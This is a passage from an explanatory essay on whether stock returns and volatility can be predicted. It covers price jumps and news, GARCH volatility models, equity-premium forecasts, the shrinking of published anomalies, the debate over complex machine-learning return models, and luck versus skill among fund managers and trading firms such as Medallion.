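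Joulin and colleagues suggested that most jumps come from shortages of people willing to trade. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. At any instant, the offers for a company's shares add up to only about a hundred-thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the company's value. Traders who post offers risk selling just before a rise or buying just before a fall, so they cancel their offers when they become nervous, and an ordinary order can then move the price a long way. Consistent with this, the largest price moves did not generally coincide with the largest trading volumes. They also doubted that private information caused the jumps, since an insider like the one in Kyle's model would trade in a way that avoided conspicuous jumps.

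The more recent *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2021) examines the minutes before and after price jumps in 300 US shares from 2015 to 2020. Only 1,073 of 106,680 groups of jumps, about 1%, began close to a news item. This share understates the role of news, because companies publish most of their important news outside trading hours and the count left out episodes in which many shares jumped together. Jumps that followed news came abruptly. Before the other jumps, volatility rose gradually, and afterwards it fell more slowly than it did after news. Other researchers had found the same two patterns in Amazon book sales and YouTube views, where some surges follow publicity and others spread by word of mouth.

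*Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) classifies jumps by their shape, without relying on a news feed. Of 37,452 jumps between 2015 and 2022, only 4.3% came within three minutes of a news item, but about half had the lopsided shape of a reaction to an outside shock. One reason for the gap is that news feeds miss relevant events. On 24 September 2019, 248 shares jumped in the same minute when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, but a feed of company news did not link the announcement to any of them.

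Aubrun and colleagues think that contagion explains much of the rest. One share jumps because of its own trading, and traders in other shares treat the jump as news. Those shares then appear to react to an outside event when there was none. The number of shares that jump together varies as one would expect from a chain reaction, with many small groups and a few very large ones. But Aubrun and colleagues admit that the shape of activity around a jump is an uncertain guide to its cause. Activity also builds up before a scheduled announcement, so a jump caused by news can look as if the market generated it.

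Other researchers find a much closer link between jumps and news. *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites studies in which jumps tend to follow soon after information arrives, including one on analysts' recommendations. The studies define news and jumps differently. Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2026), in *Fact or friction*, examined trades at millisecond precision and found that many apparent jumps are really short bursts of volatility. True jumps are rare and account for very little of the total movement in prices. Counts of one-minute jumps are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about what moves prices overall. The frequent bursts without news still need an explanation, though, and a shortage of offers in the order book is at least as plausible a cause of a burst as of a jump.

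### How much a purchase moves the price

Shortages in the order book may explain price moves that last minutes, but they less obviously explain a market that stays high for years. Cutler and colleagues suggested that investors who take the price as the best measure of value will not sell just because it has risen. When many investors behave this way, the few who trade on their own opinions can move prices a great deal. In the crash of October 1987, the owners of the vast majority of shares did not trade.

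In 2021 Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen turned this idea into the inelastic markets hypothesis, which holds that total demand for shares responds only weakly to their price. Suppose funds own all the shares in a market and must keep 80% of their money in shares and 20% in bonds. They hold $800 billion of shares and $200 billion of bonds. Savers then move $10 billion from their own bonds into these funds. The number of shares is fixed, so the funds as a group cannot buy more. They bid up the price until shares are again 80% of their holdings, with $840 billion in shares and $210 billion in bonds. The funds try to spend $8 billion of the new money on shares, and the market's value rises by $40 billion, five times as much.

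Gabaix and Koijen estimated that each dollar that moves into shares raises the total value of the US market by about $5. If they are right, ordinary shifts of savings could produce much of the volatility that dividends cannot explain.

The arithmetic behind the mechanism is sound, but the size of the effect is open to dispute. Estimating it requires purchases unrelated to news, because investors who buy after good news would make the effect of purchases look larger than it is. Gabaix and Koijen used the unusual purchases of particular large investors, which may still reflect something those investors knew. Flexible investors should also sell when prices rise without good reason, since later returns will then be lower. Gabaix and Koijen reply that hedge funds are too small to offset other investors. Shleifer and Vishny's account of managers whose clients withdraw money when a mispricing grows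 supports that reply, but it does not establish whether the multiplier is five or closer to one.

### Forecasting the size of moves

Whatever causes large price moves, forecasters can use their tendency to cluster, known as volatility clustering, to predict the size of the next ones. Robert Engle published the first widely used model of it in 1982, and Tim Bollerslev extended it in 1986 to a family called GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, which roughly means that volatility changes and depends on its own past). The simplest version, GARCH(1,1), is

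tomorrow's variance = ω + α × (today's surprise)² + β × today's variance

Today's surprise is the return minus its expected value, and today's variance is the forecast made yesterday. The weight α sets how strongly volatility reacts to a surprise, and β sets how much of the old forecast carries over. The constant ω pulls the forecast back towards its long-run level and equals (1 − α − β) times the long-run variance.

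Suppose long-run volatility is 1% a day, α is 0.08 and β is 0.90. Measuring returns in percent, the long-run variance is 1 and ω is 0.02. After a stretch of ordinary days, the market falls by 4%. The next day's variance is

0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.20

The forecast volatility is the square root of 2.20, or about 1.5%. A 4% rise would give the same forecast, since the formula squares the surprise. The extra variance then shrinks by 2% a day on average and halves in about 34 trading days. Forecast volatility is still 1.35% on the twentieth day after the fall and 1.05% on the 120th.

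Mixing calm and turbulent days gives returns fatter tails than a bell curve, even if each day's surprise follows a bell curve. With these weights the kurtosis is about 4.4, compared with 3 for a bell curve and 14.3 in Pesaran's S&P 500 data, so clustering of this kind explains only some of the extreme days. Researchers often assume that the surprises themselves also have fat tails.

The formula gives a reasonable idea of how large market moves will be once turbulence has started, but it is slow to predict the end of a calm period. On Friday 16 October 1987 the S&P index fell 5.16%. Starting from ordinary volatility, the weights above give a volatility forecast of 1.7% for Monday. The index fell 20.47% that day, nearly twelve times the forecast, so the formula was almost no help in foreseeing the crash. For Tuesday it gives 6.0%, and the market rose 5.33% that day and 9.10% the day after.

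Volatility clustering has lasted even though traders know about it. Trading removes predictable rises and falls, but a forecast of a large move in an unknown direction gives no reason to buy a share or bet against it. At most, the share price falls once, when people start to expect more turbulence, because they want a higher return for bearing it. Cutler and colleagues estimated that an unexpected doubling of volatility lowers US share prices by about 2.5%.

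Some contracts pay out on the size of a price move. Suppose a share costs $100, and a contract pays the dollar amount of tomorrow's price change, up or down. With daily volatility at 1% the average payout is about 80 cents, and at 1.5% it is about $1.20. If a turbulent day raised forecast volatility from 1% to 1.5% and the contract still cost 80 cents, buyers would gain about 40 cents on average, and their purchases would push its price up towards $1.20. Combinations of options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, work in much the same way. Competition among traders removes the easy profit by making the contract's price rise and fall with the forecast, but it does not make the share's moves equally large every day.

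## Statistical evidence on forecasting returns

Return forecasts have a much weaker record than volatility forecasts. Some patterns in returns are real, but most are small, and many have faded since researchers reported them. The evidence also varies by time horizon, and between forecasts that compare shares with one another and forecasts of the whole market.

### Days and weeks

Alfred Cowles, an American investment adviser, published the first large test of forecasters in 1933. He collected about 7,500 share recommendations that 16 financial services made between 1928 and mid-1932. On average, the recommended shares did about 1.4 percentage points a year worse than the market. Cowles also simulated forecasting records by drawing cards at random and found that luck could account for even the best services' results.

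In 1937 Cowles and Herbert Jones reported that rises in stock prices followed rises more often than chance would suggest. But some of their figures were averages of prices over a period, and averaging itself makes rises tend to follow rises. Suppose a price is $100 until the middle of June, then jumps to $110 and stays there. The monthly averages are $100 in May, $105 in June and $110 in July, so one jump looks like two rises in a row. In 1960 Holbrook Working showed that successive changes in such averages have a correlation of about 0.25 even if the price follows a random walk. Cowles revised the earlier result that year and found much less persistence, which was closer to what Kendall had found in British share prices.

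Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay found a clearer departure from a random walk in 1988. If weekly returns are uncorrelated, the variance of two-week returns is exactly twice the variance of one-week returns. Lo and MacKinlay therefore calculated

variance ratio = variance of two-week returns ÷ (2 × variance of one-week returns)

which equals 1 plus the correlation between one week's return and the next. They used 1,216 weeks of US data from 1962 to 1985. For an index that gave every share the same weight, the ratio was 1.30, far too high to be chance. For an index weighted by company size it was 1.08, and for the typical individual share it was 0.97.

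An average of shares can be predictable even if no share is predictable from its own past. Suppose good economic news raises the share prices of large companies this week and of small companies next week. Each share moves once, so its own returns show no pattern, but the index rises in both weeks. Part of the delay is only in the recorded prices, because the last recorded price of a rarely traded share may predate the news, and nobody can still buy at that price. Lo and MacKinlay argued that stale prices could not explain the whole delay.

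A weekly correlation of 0.30 means that last week's return explains 9% of the variation in this week's, which would be very profitable if trading on it were cheap. But the pattern was strongest among small shares, which cost the most to trade. For the S&P 500 futures that Pesaran studied, which anyone can trade cheaply, the correlation between one day's return and the next was slightly negative.

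### Winners and losers

Comparing shares with one another has worked better than forecasting each share alone. In 1993 Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman sorted US shares by their returns over the previous six months, bought the top tenth, bet against the bottom tenth and held both positions for six months. Between 1965 and 1989 this earned about 12% a year, which ordinary market risk did not explain. The effect is called momentum, and Berk thinks even a rational market would show it. Part of the first-year gain disappeared over the next two years.

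Döbelt (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, recounts later work that found a large part of the pattern's profit came from whole industries doing well or badly, so a buyer of past winners was often buying last year's best industry. Over a single week the pattern reverses, and shares that have just risen tend to do worse than those that have just fallen.

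Momentum investing also loses heavily at times. Kent Daniel and Tobias Moskowitz found that 14 of its 15 worst months came after two-year periods in which the market had fallen. The losers, the shares that have done worst, are then companies that investors expect to fail, and their shares rebound hardest when the market recovers. From March to May 2009 the worst-performing tenth of US shares rose 163% and the best-performing tenth rose 8%, so anyone who had bet against the losers suffered enormous losses. This gives some support to the view that momentum profits are a reward for risk, although that view presumably requires investors to have known about the danger beforehand.

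### The whole market over years

For the market as a whole, researchers have mostly studied the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the return on short-term government debt. In the 1980s several researchers found that the premium tended to be higher when share prices were low relative to dividends. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French reported in 1988 that the dividend–price ratio explained less than 5% of the variation in monthly or quarterly returns, but often more than 25% of the variation in returns over two to four years.

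A forecast that explains little of the variation in yearly returns can explain more over several years if the conditions behind it last. Suppose the expected yearly return has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and the unexpected part has a standard deviation of 17. The forecast then explains 16/(16 + 289), or about 5%, of the variation in yearly returns. If the expected return stays the same for four years, its standard deviation over the whole period quadruples to 16 points. The unexpected parts partly cancel, so their standard deviation only doubles, to 34. The share explained rises to 256/(256 + 1,156), or about 18%. But the same data contain only a quarter as many separate four-year periods as years, so the evidence that returns are predictable is no stronger.

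A further problem is that the dividend–price ratio changes slowly. In any finite record, a ratio that is above its average for that record will usually be lower later, even if it has no tendency to return to a fixed level. Dividends are fairly steady, so the ratio falls mainly because prices rise. A researcher looking back therefore sees high ratios followed by good returns, even if nobody could have predicted those returns. Robert Stambaugh calculated the size of this bias in 1999.

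In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Welch and Goyal tested the variables other researchers had proposed, including interest rates, inflation and several measures of how expensive shares were. They re-estimated each forecast using only data an investor would have had at the time, and compared it with the average equity premium up to that date. In a 2004 draft, they concluded that "not a single one" would have helped a real investor. For the published version, they also looked at performance within the sample, and found that the forecasts had mostly been poor both in and out of sample for 30 years.

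Campbell and Thompson replied that no sensible investor would have used some of those forecasts, and they imposed two rules. The investor ignored a predictor if the data implied that it worked in the opposite direction from what theory and the full record suggested, and replaced any negative forecast of the premium with zero. These rules almost always improved the forecasts and never made them worse.

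Campbell and Thompson forecast monthly returns better with a valuation formula than by fitting valuation ratios, such as the dividend–price ratio, to past returns. A formula that gives a share's price from its dividend, discount rate and growth also gives the return that investors should expect at the current price. The monthly out-of-sample R² ranged from 0.24% to 0.97% for forecasts taken straight from the formula, and from −0.66% to 0.32% for the fitted ones. The formula leaves out a lot, but it doesn't change with each new year of volatile returns. The improvement over forecasting with the past average return was largest between 1927 and 1956 and smallest after 1980.

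### What half a percent is worth

Even an R² this small is useful to investors who hold more shares when the forecast return is higher. Suppose the expected return above the risk-free rate is 0% in half of all months and 1% in the other half. Someone who always holds $100 of shares earns an average of 50 cents a month above the risk-free rate. Someone who holds nothing in the 0% months and $200 in the 1% months has the same average holding but earns an average of $1.

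Campbell and Thompson's rule of thumb, that the gain is roughly the R² divided by the squared Sharpe ratio, comes from an exact formula for a mean–variance investor, who values a portfolio at its expected return minus a penalty proportional to its variance. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio, and let γ (gamma) measure the investor's dislike of risk. The investor's average return above the risk-free rate is

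without a forecast: S² ÷ γ

with a forecast: (S² + R²) ÷ (γ × (1 − R²))

The forecast therefore raises the average by a fraction

[R² ÷ (1 − R²)] × [(1 + S²) ÷ S²]

which does not depend on γ. For US shares S is about 0.11, so S² is 0.0121. With an R² of 0.5%, the fraction is (0.005 ÷ 0.995) × (1.0121 ÷ 0.0121), or 0.42. The forecast raises the investor's average return by about 42%.

The Sharpe ratio rises only from 0.11 to about 0.13 because the investor also takes more risk. Campbell and Thompson also calculated the gain from using forecasts for an investor who could not bet against shares or borrow more than half the value of the portfolio. It was commonly around half a percentage point a year before trading costs.

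### The predictors after 2008

Researchers kept proposing new predictors after 2008. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 variables from 26 later papers, along with the original 17, on data through 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a statistically significant link with returns, even within the sample. Half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A few still did reasonably well on both tests.

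*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov with data to 2020, gives the results for each variable. Only 16 of its 54 tests had a positive out-of-sample R². One predictor, which Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt built from the valuations of many groups of shares, explained 3.8% of the variation in monthly returns within the sample but had an R² of −2.2% outside it. The best results came from yearly data, where a measure of company profits not yet received as cash had an out-of-sample R² of 12% to 17%. But a yearly series contains few observations, and after dozens of tests some variables will do well by luck.

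A negative R² does not prove that returns are unpredictable. Campbell and Thompson point out, following Todd Clark and Kenneth West, that a forecaster who uses a predictor has to estimate an extra number from limited data. If the predictor is useless, errors in that estimate make the forecast worse than the past average, so the expected R² is below zero. An R² of zero is therefore weak evidence that the predictor contains some information about returns, but it does not help an investor, who has to forecast with the estimated number.

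### Patterns that shrink once researchers report them

In finance, an anomaly is a pattern in returns that a standard model of risk does not explain. Momentum is one, and researchers have reported hundreds. They usually judge an anomaly by its t-statistic, which is the average return from trading on it divided by the uncertainty in that average. By convention, a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 counts as significant, because a worthless pattern would produce one that extreme only about 5% of the time.

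The usual 5% significance threshold suits a single test. If researchers test 300 worthless patterns, about 15 will pass by chance, and those are the ones most likely to be published. Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu counted 316 published factors, or patterns meant to explain returns, and argued in 2016 that a new one should need a t-statistic above 3. They concluded that most of the published findings were probably false. The strictest standard correction for 316 tests would require a t-statistic of about 3.8. The right threshold is unknown because nobody knows how many failed tests went unpublished.

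In a 2016 study, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked 97 published predictors of individual share returns beyond the periods the original papers had studied. Returns from these predictors were 26% lower than in the original period during the years between its end and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 10% a year in the original data would thus have earned about 7.4% before publication and 4.2% after it.

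Chance can explain the first fall in returns, since a pattern that arose by luck should weaken as soon as it is tested on new data. It can't easily explain the further fall after publication, which McLean and Pontiff attributed to investors who read the research and traded on it. The anomalies that kept more of their returns tended to be in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, as one would expect from Shleifer and Vishny's account of traders who cannot wait for a mispricing to correct.

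Researchers also disagree about how many of the original findings hold up. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reconstructed 452 anomalies and reported in 2020 that 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. At a stricter threshold of 2.78, which adjusts for multiple testing, 82% failed. Their main change was to reduce the influence of tiny companies, which make up about 60% of US-listed stocks but only about 3% of total market value. Many anomalies existed mainly among those companies.

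Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen found nearly the opposite in 2023, with about 82% of US factors replicating. They left out patterns that the original papers had not found significant, and they measured returns after subtracting what market risk would earn. They also limited the weight of the largest companies, whose individual returns can otherwise dominate a pattern, and analysed related factors together, so that evidence for one version of momentum, for example, counted towards the others. They grouped 153 factors into 13 themes and found that most also worked across 93 countries.

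Excluding claims that nobody had made is clearly fair. How to treat small companies depends on the purpose, because a pattern confined to the shares of very small companies may be real but still useless to a large fund. Neither replication rate measures how much an investor would have kept after trading costs.

### Machine learning

Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu published the standard comparison of machine-learning methods in 2020, using monthly returns on nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016 and more than 900 predictors. They measured out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero, which is harder to beat than a share's past average return because that average is so noisy. An ordinary linear model with all the predictors did much worse than the zero forecast, with an R² of −3.46%. A linear model with only three predictors reached 0.16%, and the best neural network reached 0.40%.

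Neural networks can pick up interactions between variables that a linear model misses, such as a signal that matters only for small companies. But as Döbelt recounts, the gains from using them were concentrated in shares that are difficult to trade against. Döbelt tested a network that reads each share's daily returns in order and predicts which S&P 500 shares will do better than the median one the next day. For each of the 27 years ending in 2024, Döbelt trained the network on the previous three years of data and then had it trade. No year after 2008 came close to the profits of the late 1990s, though 2020 was a partial exception. The network's forecasts came mainly from short-term reversal and industry momentum, which researchers had described in the 1990s.

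Models of individual shares have a lot of data to learn from, but the whole market has only about 1,100 monthly returns since 1926. The textbook advice for such a small sample is to estimate as few parameters as possible. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argued for the opposite in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, claiming to prove that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are and that models with more parameters than observations do better.

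Their most striking test used 15 predictors, mostly from Welch and Goyal's list. They turned these into as many as 12,000 new variables, each the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the 15 predictors, which let the model represent curved relationships and interactions between predictors. The model had one parameter for each variable. Every month they trained it on only the latest 12 months of returns, used it to forecast the next month's return, and set the shareholding in proportion to the forecast.

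### How a model with more parameters than data can forecast

Suppose a model with one variable is fitted to a single month of data, in which the return was 2% and the variable was 0.1. To fit that return exactly, the coefficient must be 20, with returns measured in percentage points. If the variable is 1 the next month, the model forecasts a return of 20%, which is implausibly high for one month.

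If the model also includes a second variable, which was 1 in the first month, infinitely many pairs of coefficients fit the data. The method uses the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is about 0.2 and 1.98. If the two variables are 1 and 0.5 next month, the forecast is about 1.2%. The larger model also fits the data perfectly, but it can do so with small coefficients because many pairs fit.

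Forecasts are worst when a model has about as many parameters as observations, because only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly and those coefficients may be extreme. Adding more parameters allows smaller coefficients and makes forecasts more stable again. Statisticians call this double descent because the error falls, spikes and then falls again. Many models also penalize large coefficients, which shrinks them further.

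*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025), a set of lecture slides, reports how a trading strategy performed on US shares between 1926 and 2020. The strategy's returns rose with the number of parameters in its model, and its annual Sharpe ratio reached about 0.4. Its return above what market risk would earn had a t-statistic of 2.9. Kelly, who teaches at Yale and works for the investment firm AQR, advises using as many parameters as one can compute.

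A strategy can do this even if its out-of-sample R² is negative. The R² penalises forecasts that get the direction right but overstate the size, as in the earlier example with four monthly returns, and a trader can correct the overstatement by making every bet smaller.

### What the critics think the model does

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows algebraically that when there are far more variables than months of training data, the model's forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns it trained on. The weight on each past return depends on how closely the predictors at that time resembled the current ones.

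With a century of training data, this would be a sensible procedure. When shares are expensive, the model would forecast returns by averaging those that followed earlier periods when shares were about as expensive. But the model has only 12 months of data, and most of the predictors, such as the dividend–price ratio, change slowly, so the most similar month is nearly always the last one. The model therefore gives recent returns the most weight, which amounts to a momentum strategy for the whole market. When the predictors are volatile, all the past months are less similar to the present, so the model makes smaller bets.

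Nagel built a simple rule designed to do the same two things as the complex model. It gives the latest monthly return a weight of 12/78, the one before 11/78 and so on, then divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. The rule earned an excess return with a t-statistic of 3.7, against 2.4 for Nagel's version of the complex model. After controlling for the rule, the complex model's excess return fell by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

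The similarity might still mean that the model had learned from the data that momentum works. Nagel tested this by adding an artificial component to the returns, so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that was learning should have switched direction, or at least stopped betting on momentum. Nagel found that the model still gave positive weights to recent returns, and it lost money. Nagel also replaced the predictors with artificial ones that moved as slowly and were volatile at the same times, but had lost most of any information about future returns. The information ratio, the excess return divided by its standard deviation, fell only from 0.255 to 0.228.

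In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied that these and other challenges have little bearing on the original findings. According to Nagel, the strategy failed in their own test with artificial predictors. Nagel attributes the failure to the predictors' constant volatility, which removed the model's signal for when to bet less. This seems right, because the two tests differ only in that respect.

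Researchers also disagree about how to average results. Because the variables are random, they repeat the exercise with many sets of them. Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of larger models disappears if one averages the forecasts before measuring their performance. Kelly and Malamud answered that averaging many small models creates one large model, so the small models do well only because they have become complex. This is a fair point about the meaning of "complex", but it makes the claim that complexity improves forecasts harder to test, since a successful combination of simple forecasts then counts as evidence for it.

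### Collapsing to an average

Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, showed that with a heavy penalty on large coefficients, the model's forecasts have a 97.5% correlation with the average return of the past 12 months. The penalty shrinks the effect of every predictor towards zero and leaves only the average.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, explained why adding parameters reduces forecast errors even if the predictors are useless. In that case, for large samples and idealised variables, fitting noise without a penalty adds

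variance of returns ÷ (number of parameters per observation − 1)

to the average squared error. With two parameters per month of data, the extra error equals the variance of the returns themselves. With 11 it is a tenth of that, and with 1,000 it is a thousandth. The error shrinks because the predictors have less and less influence on the forecast, so the improvement is no sign that the model has found anything.

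Guo and colleagues then let the model include the past average explicitly, as most forecasting models do, and compared its timing strategy with one that used only the average return of the past 12 months. The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios.

| | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Timing with the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
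| Timing with 12,000 variables and a moderate penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The complex model did about as well as the plain average in both halves of the sample. Both strategies beat the market before 1975, when the past year's return was a useful predictor, and did much worse afterwards. When Guo and colleagues gave the model predictors from randomly chosen other periods, about two-thirds of the resulting strategies had a higher Sharpe ratio than the one with the correct predictors. They also used past data to set the model's penalty, and in 48% of months this selected the largest penalty available, which in effect switches the predictors off.

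These results undermine the claim that a large model can learn to time the market from 12 months of data, but they do not refute the general case for large models. Nagel accepts that a large model with a suitable penalty may beat a small one if it has enough data. A related model that compared many shares did substantially better with 30 years of training data than with one, which suggests that it was learning something. The model of the whole market did better with one year than with longer periods, as one would expect if its profits came from momentum.

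*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) treats the dispute as still open and argues that complex models can coexist with sparse ones, which rely on few signals. Forecasts of S&P 500 returns remain poor. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) tested a range of models on monthly returns using nine predictors, including momentum. All the models that minimised squared errors had a negative out-of-sample R². Models that treated the sign and the size of the return separately were more reliable.

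### Predictability that nobody can find

Kelly and Malamud have also made a different argument, that poor forecasts may hide a great deal of predictability. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, extend the point that even a useless predictor is expected to have a negative R². They calculate how badly a given model should do if there were nothing to learn, and call this the limits-to-learning gap, L. If the model does less badly than that, some of the variation must be predictable:

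true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L) ÷ (1 + L)

Suppose a model fitted to pure noise should have an R² of −30%, so L is 0.3. If the model's R² on actual returns is −4%, the true R² is at least (0.3 − 0.04) ÷ 1.3, or 20%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the true R² for monthly US market returns is at least 20%, although their own forecasts had a negative R² and the best existing models reach only 1% to 2%.

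By Campbell and Thompson's formula, an investor who could use a monthly R² of 20% would multiply their average return above the risk-free rate by about 22. That profit would be too large to believe if anyone could earn it, but Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can, because the history of returns is too short to reveal the relationship. This resembles Maymin's problem, in which almost none of the possible patterns appear in the data. If Chen and colleagues are right, share prices could be largely predictable to an all-knowing observer even though investors could not profit from that predictability.

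The figure depends on assumptions that fit share returns badly. The calculation treats the unpredictable part of each return as an independent draw with a constant variance, unrelated to the predictors. But large moves cluster, and some of the predictors measure recent volatility or rise in the same crises. A model could therefore do better or worse than L implies even with the same information about future returns. Chen and colleagues do have one encouraging result, for the unexpected part of changes in the short-term interest rate. Their method implied that at least 10% of it was predictable, and a more flexible model later achieved an R² of 10%. They have no such confirmation for the stock market.

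### What a price boom foretells

Fama has defined a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and has said the evidence does not show that bubbles exist. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested this on US industries between 1926 and 2014. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then crashed, falling at least 40% within the next two years.

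Fama was right that average returns after these booms were not unusually low. About half of the booms ended in a crash, but many of the other industries kept rising, which offset the losses in the average. If 53% of booms ended in a loss of 40%, the remaining 47% would need an average gain of 45% to make up for it. An investor who bet against every boom would often have profited on individual bets but would have made little or nothing overall.

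The probability of a crash was much easier to forecast. It was about 20% after a rise of 50%, 53% after a rise of 100% and 80% after a rise of 150%. The timing was harder to forecast. In the booms that crashed, prices peaked about six months after the industry first met the definition of a boom and rose about 30% in the meantime, so an investor who sold at the first warning missed that gain.

Greenwood and colleagues found that some features helped to distinguish booms that ended in a crash. In these booms, volatility had risen more, companies had issued more new shares, and prices had accelerated towards the end. Investors who acted on these signs would have earned more than those who kept their shares. But the researchers chose among possible signs using only 40 cases, several of which belonged to the same market-wide booms and so were not independent. Data on industries in other countries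 gave similar results, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Booms in whole national markets appear to predict crashes less well than booms in single industries. William Goetzmann studied stock markets around the world since the early twentieth century and found that a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times. After a market had doubled in value, the chance that it would give back the whole gain was about 10%. One possible reason is that money can rush into a single industry because of one idea, while a national market often doubles because it is recovering from a war or a depression.

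## Investors, trading firms and AI systems that try to beat the market

People who trade with real money face a harder test than researchers who try out rules on old data, because they pay trading costs and cannot go back to choose a better rule. But thousands of people have tried to beat the market, and a few would have excellent records by luck alone. The winners are evidence against the efficient-market hypothesis only if their records are better than the best that luck would be expected to produce among so many people.

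### Luck and skill among fund managers

Most active funds trail their indexes, but this alone does not show that their managers lack skill. William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that index funds hold every share in proportion to its market value, so all other investors, taken together, must hold shares in the same proportions. Before costs, the average actively managed dollar earns the market's return, and after costs it earns less. Some managers can still be skilled enough to beat the market, as long as other investors trail it by the same total amount before costs.

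Suppose 1,000 managers have no skill, and the gap between each one's yearly return and the index's has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Over ten years, about 23 of them will beat the index by an average of more than 3.2 points a year through luck, which gives them a t-statistic above 2. Real skill is also hard to recognise, because a manager whose skill adds 2 points a year needs about 25 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

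In 2010 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French compared the records of US share funds from 1984 to 2006 with what luck would have produced. They subtracted each fund's estimated excess return from each of its monthly returns, which left imaginary funds with the same good and bad months but no excess return on average. They then drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and used the same months for every fund to preserve the funds' tendency to rise and fall together. They repeated the draw 10,000 times and ranked the funds by t-statistic each time.

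If some managers were skilled, the best real funds would have higher t-statistics than the best imaginary ones. Fama and French found that few funds earned enough to cover their costs, and that funds as a group trailed the market by about 1% a year after fees. With fees added back, the best funds did better than luck would explain, and the worst did worse. They estimated that the effect of skill on returns before fees had a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, so about one fund in six would add more than that.

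Robert Kosowski and colleagues had used a similar method in 2006 and found that a sizeable minority of managers more than covered their costs. Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu reported in 2022 that the 2006 method finds skill too often, even when no fund has any, while the Fama–French method can miss large excess returns. This is partly because a fund with a short record may get only a few months in a random draw and then look extreme by chance. The share of skilled managers is therefore uncertain, but neither method's results suggest that it is large.

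### Where the gains from skill go

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that customers of a skilled manager should not expect an excess return even if the skill is real. As a fund grows, its trades move prices more and it runs out of good ideas, so each added dollar earns less. Suppose a manager can beat the market by 4% a year with a tiny fund, loses half a percentage point of that for every $100 million under management, and charges 1%. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $600 million, when the remaining 1% equals the fee. The manager then earns $6 million a year and the customers earn the market return.

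If a good year persuades investors that the manager's starting advantage is 5%, the fund grows to $800 million and investors again earn no extra return. One year's winners therefore do no better than other funds the next year, even though investors were right to think them skilled. In this account, a fund's size is better evidence of skill than its recent return.

In 2015 Berk and Jules van Binsbergen measured skill in dollars by multiplying each fund's excess return before fees by its size. They estimated that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and that differences in skill between funds lasted for as long as ten years. The theory predicts that customers break even, but Fama and French found that they lose about 1% a year, so many evidently stay with managers who are not worth the fee.

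### Medallion and the fastest traders

The best-documented exception is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, the firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book on Simons reports that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them between 1988 and 2018. The fees rose to 5% of assets and 44% of profits. The economist Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in the fund would have grown to $398.7 million before fees. Medallion had no losing year before fees, even in 2008, and tended to do better when the market fell, so the usual rewards for risk cannot explain its profits.

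The fund's individual forecasts seem only slightly better than chance. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, as saying it was right on 50.75% of its trades. If each bet independently won or lost $1 with those odds, the average gain would be 1.5 cents. After 10,000 bets, the expected profit would be $150 with a standard deviation of $100, so a loss would still be quite possible. After a million bets, the expected profit would be $15,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, so a loss would be practically impossible. A US Senate investigation in 2014 found that the firm made more than 100,000 trades a day.

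High-frequency firms, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, also rely on many small gains. Virtu Financial disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. Some of these profits are payment for always being willing to buy or sell, and some come from speed. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange and found that traders raced to exploit an outdated price about once a minute in each large company's shares. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. A race was worth about half of the smallest possible price step per share, but the researchers estimated the total at about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

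### Why these methods stop working at larger size

A common rule of thumb says that an order moves the price by

daily volatility × √(order ÷ the share's daily trading volume)

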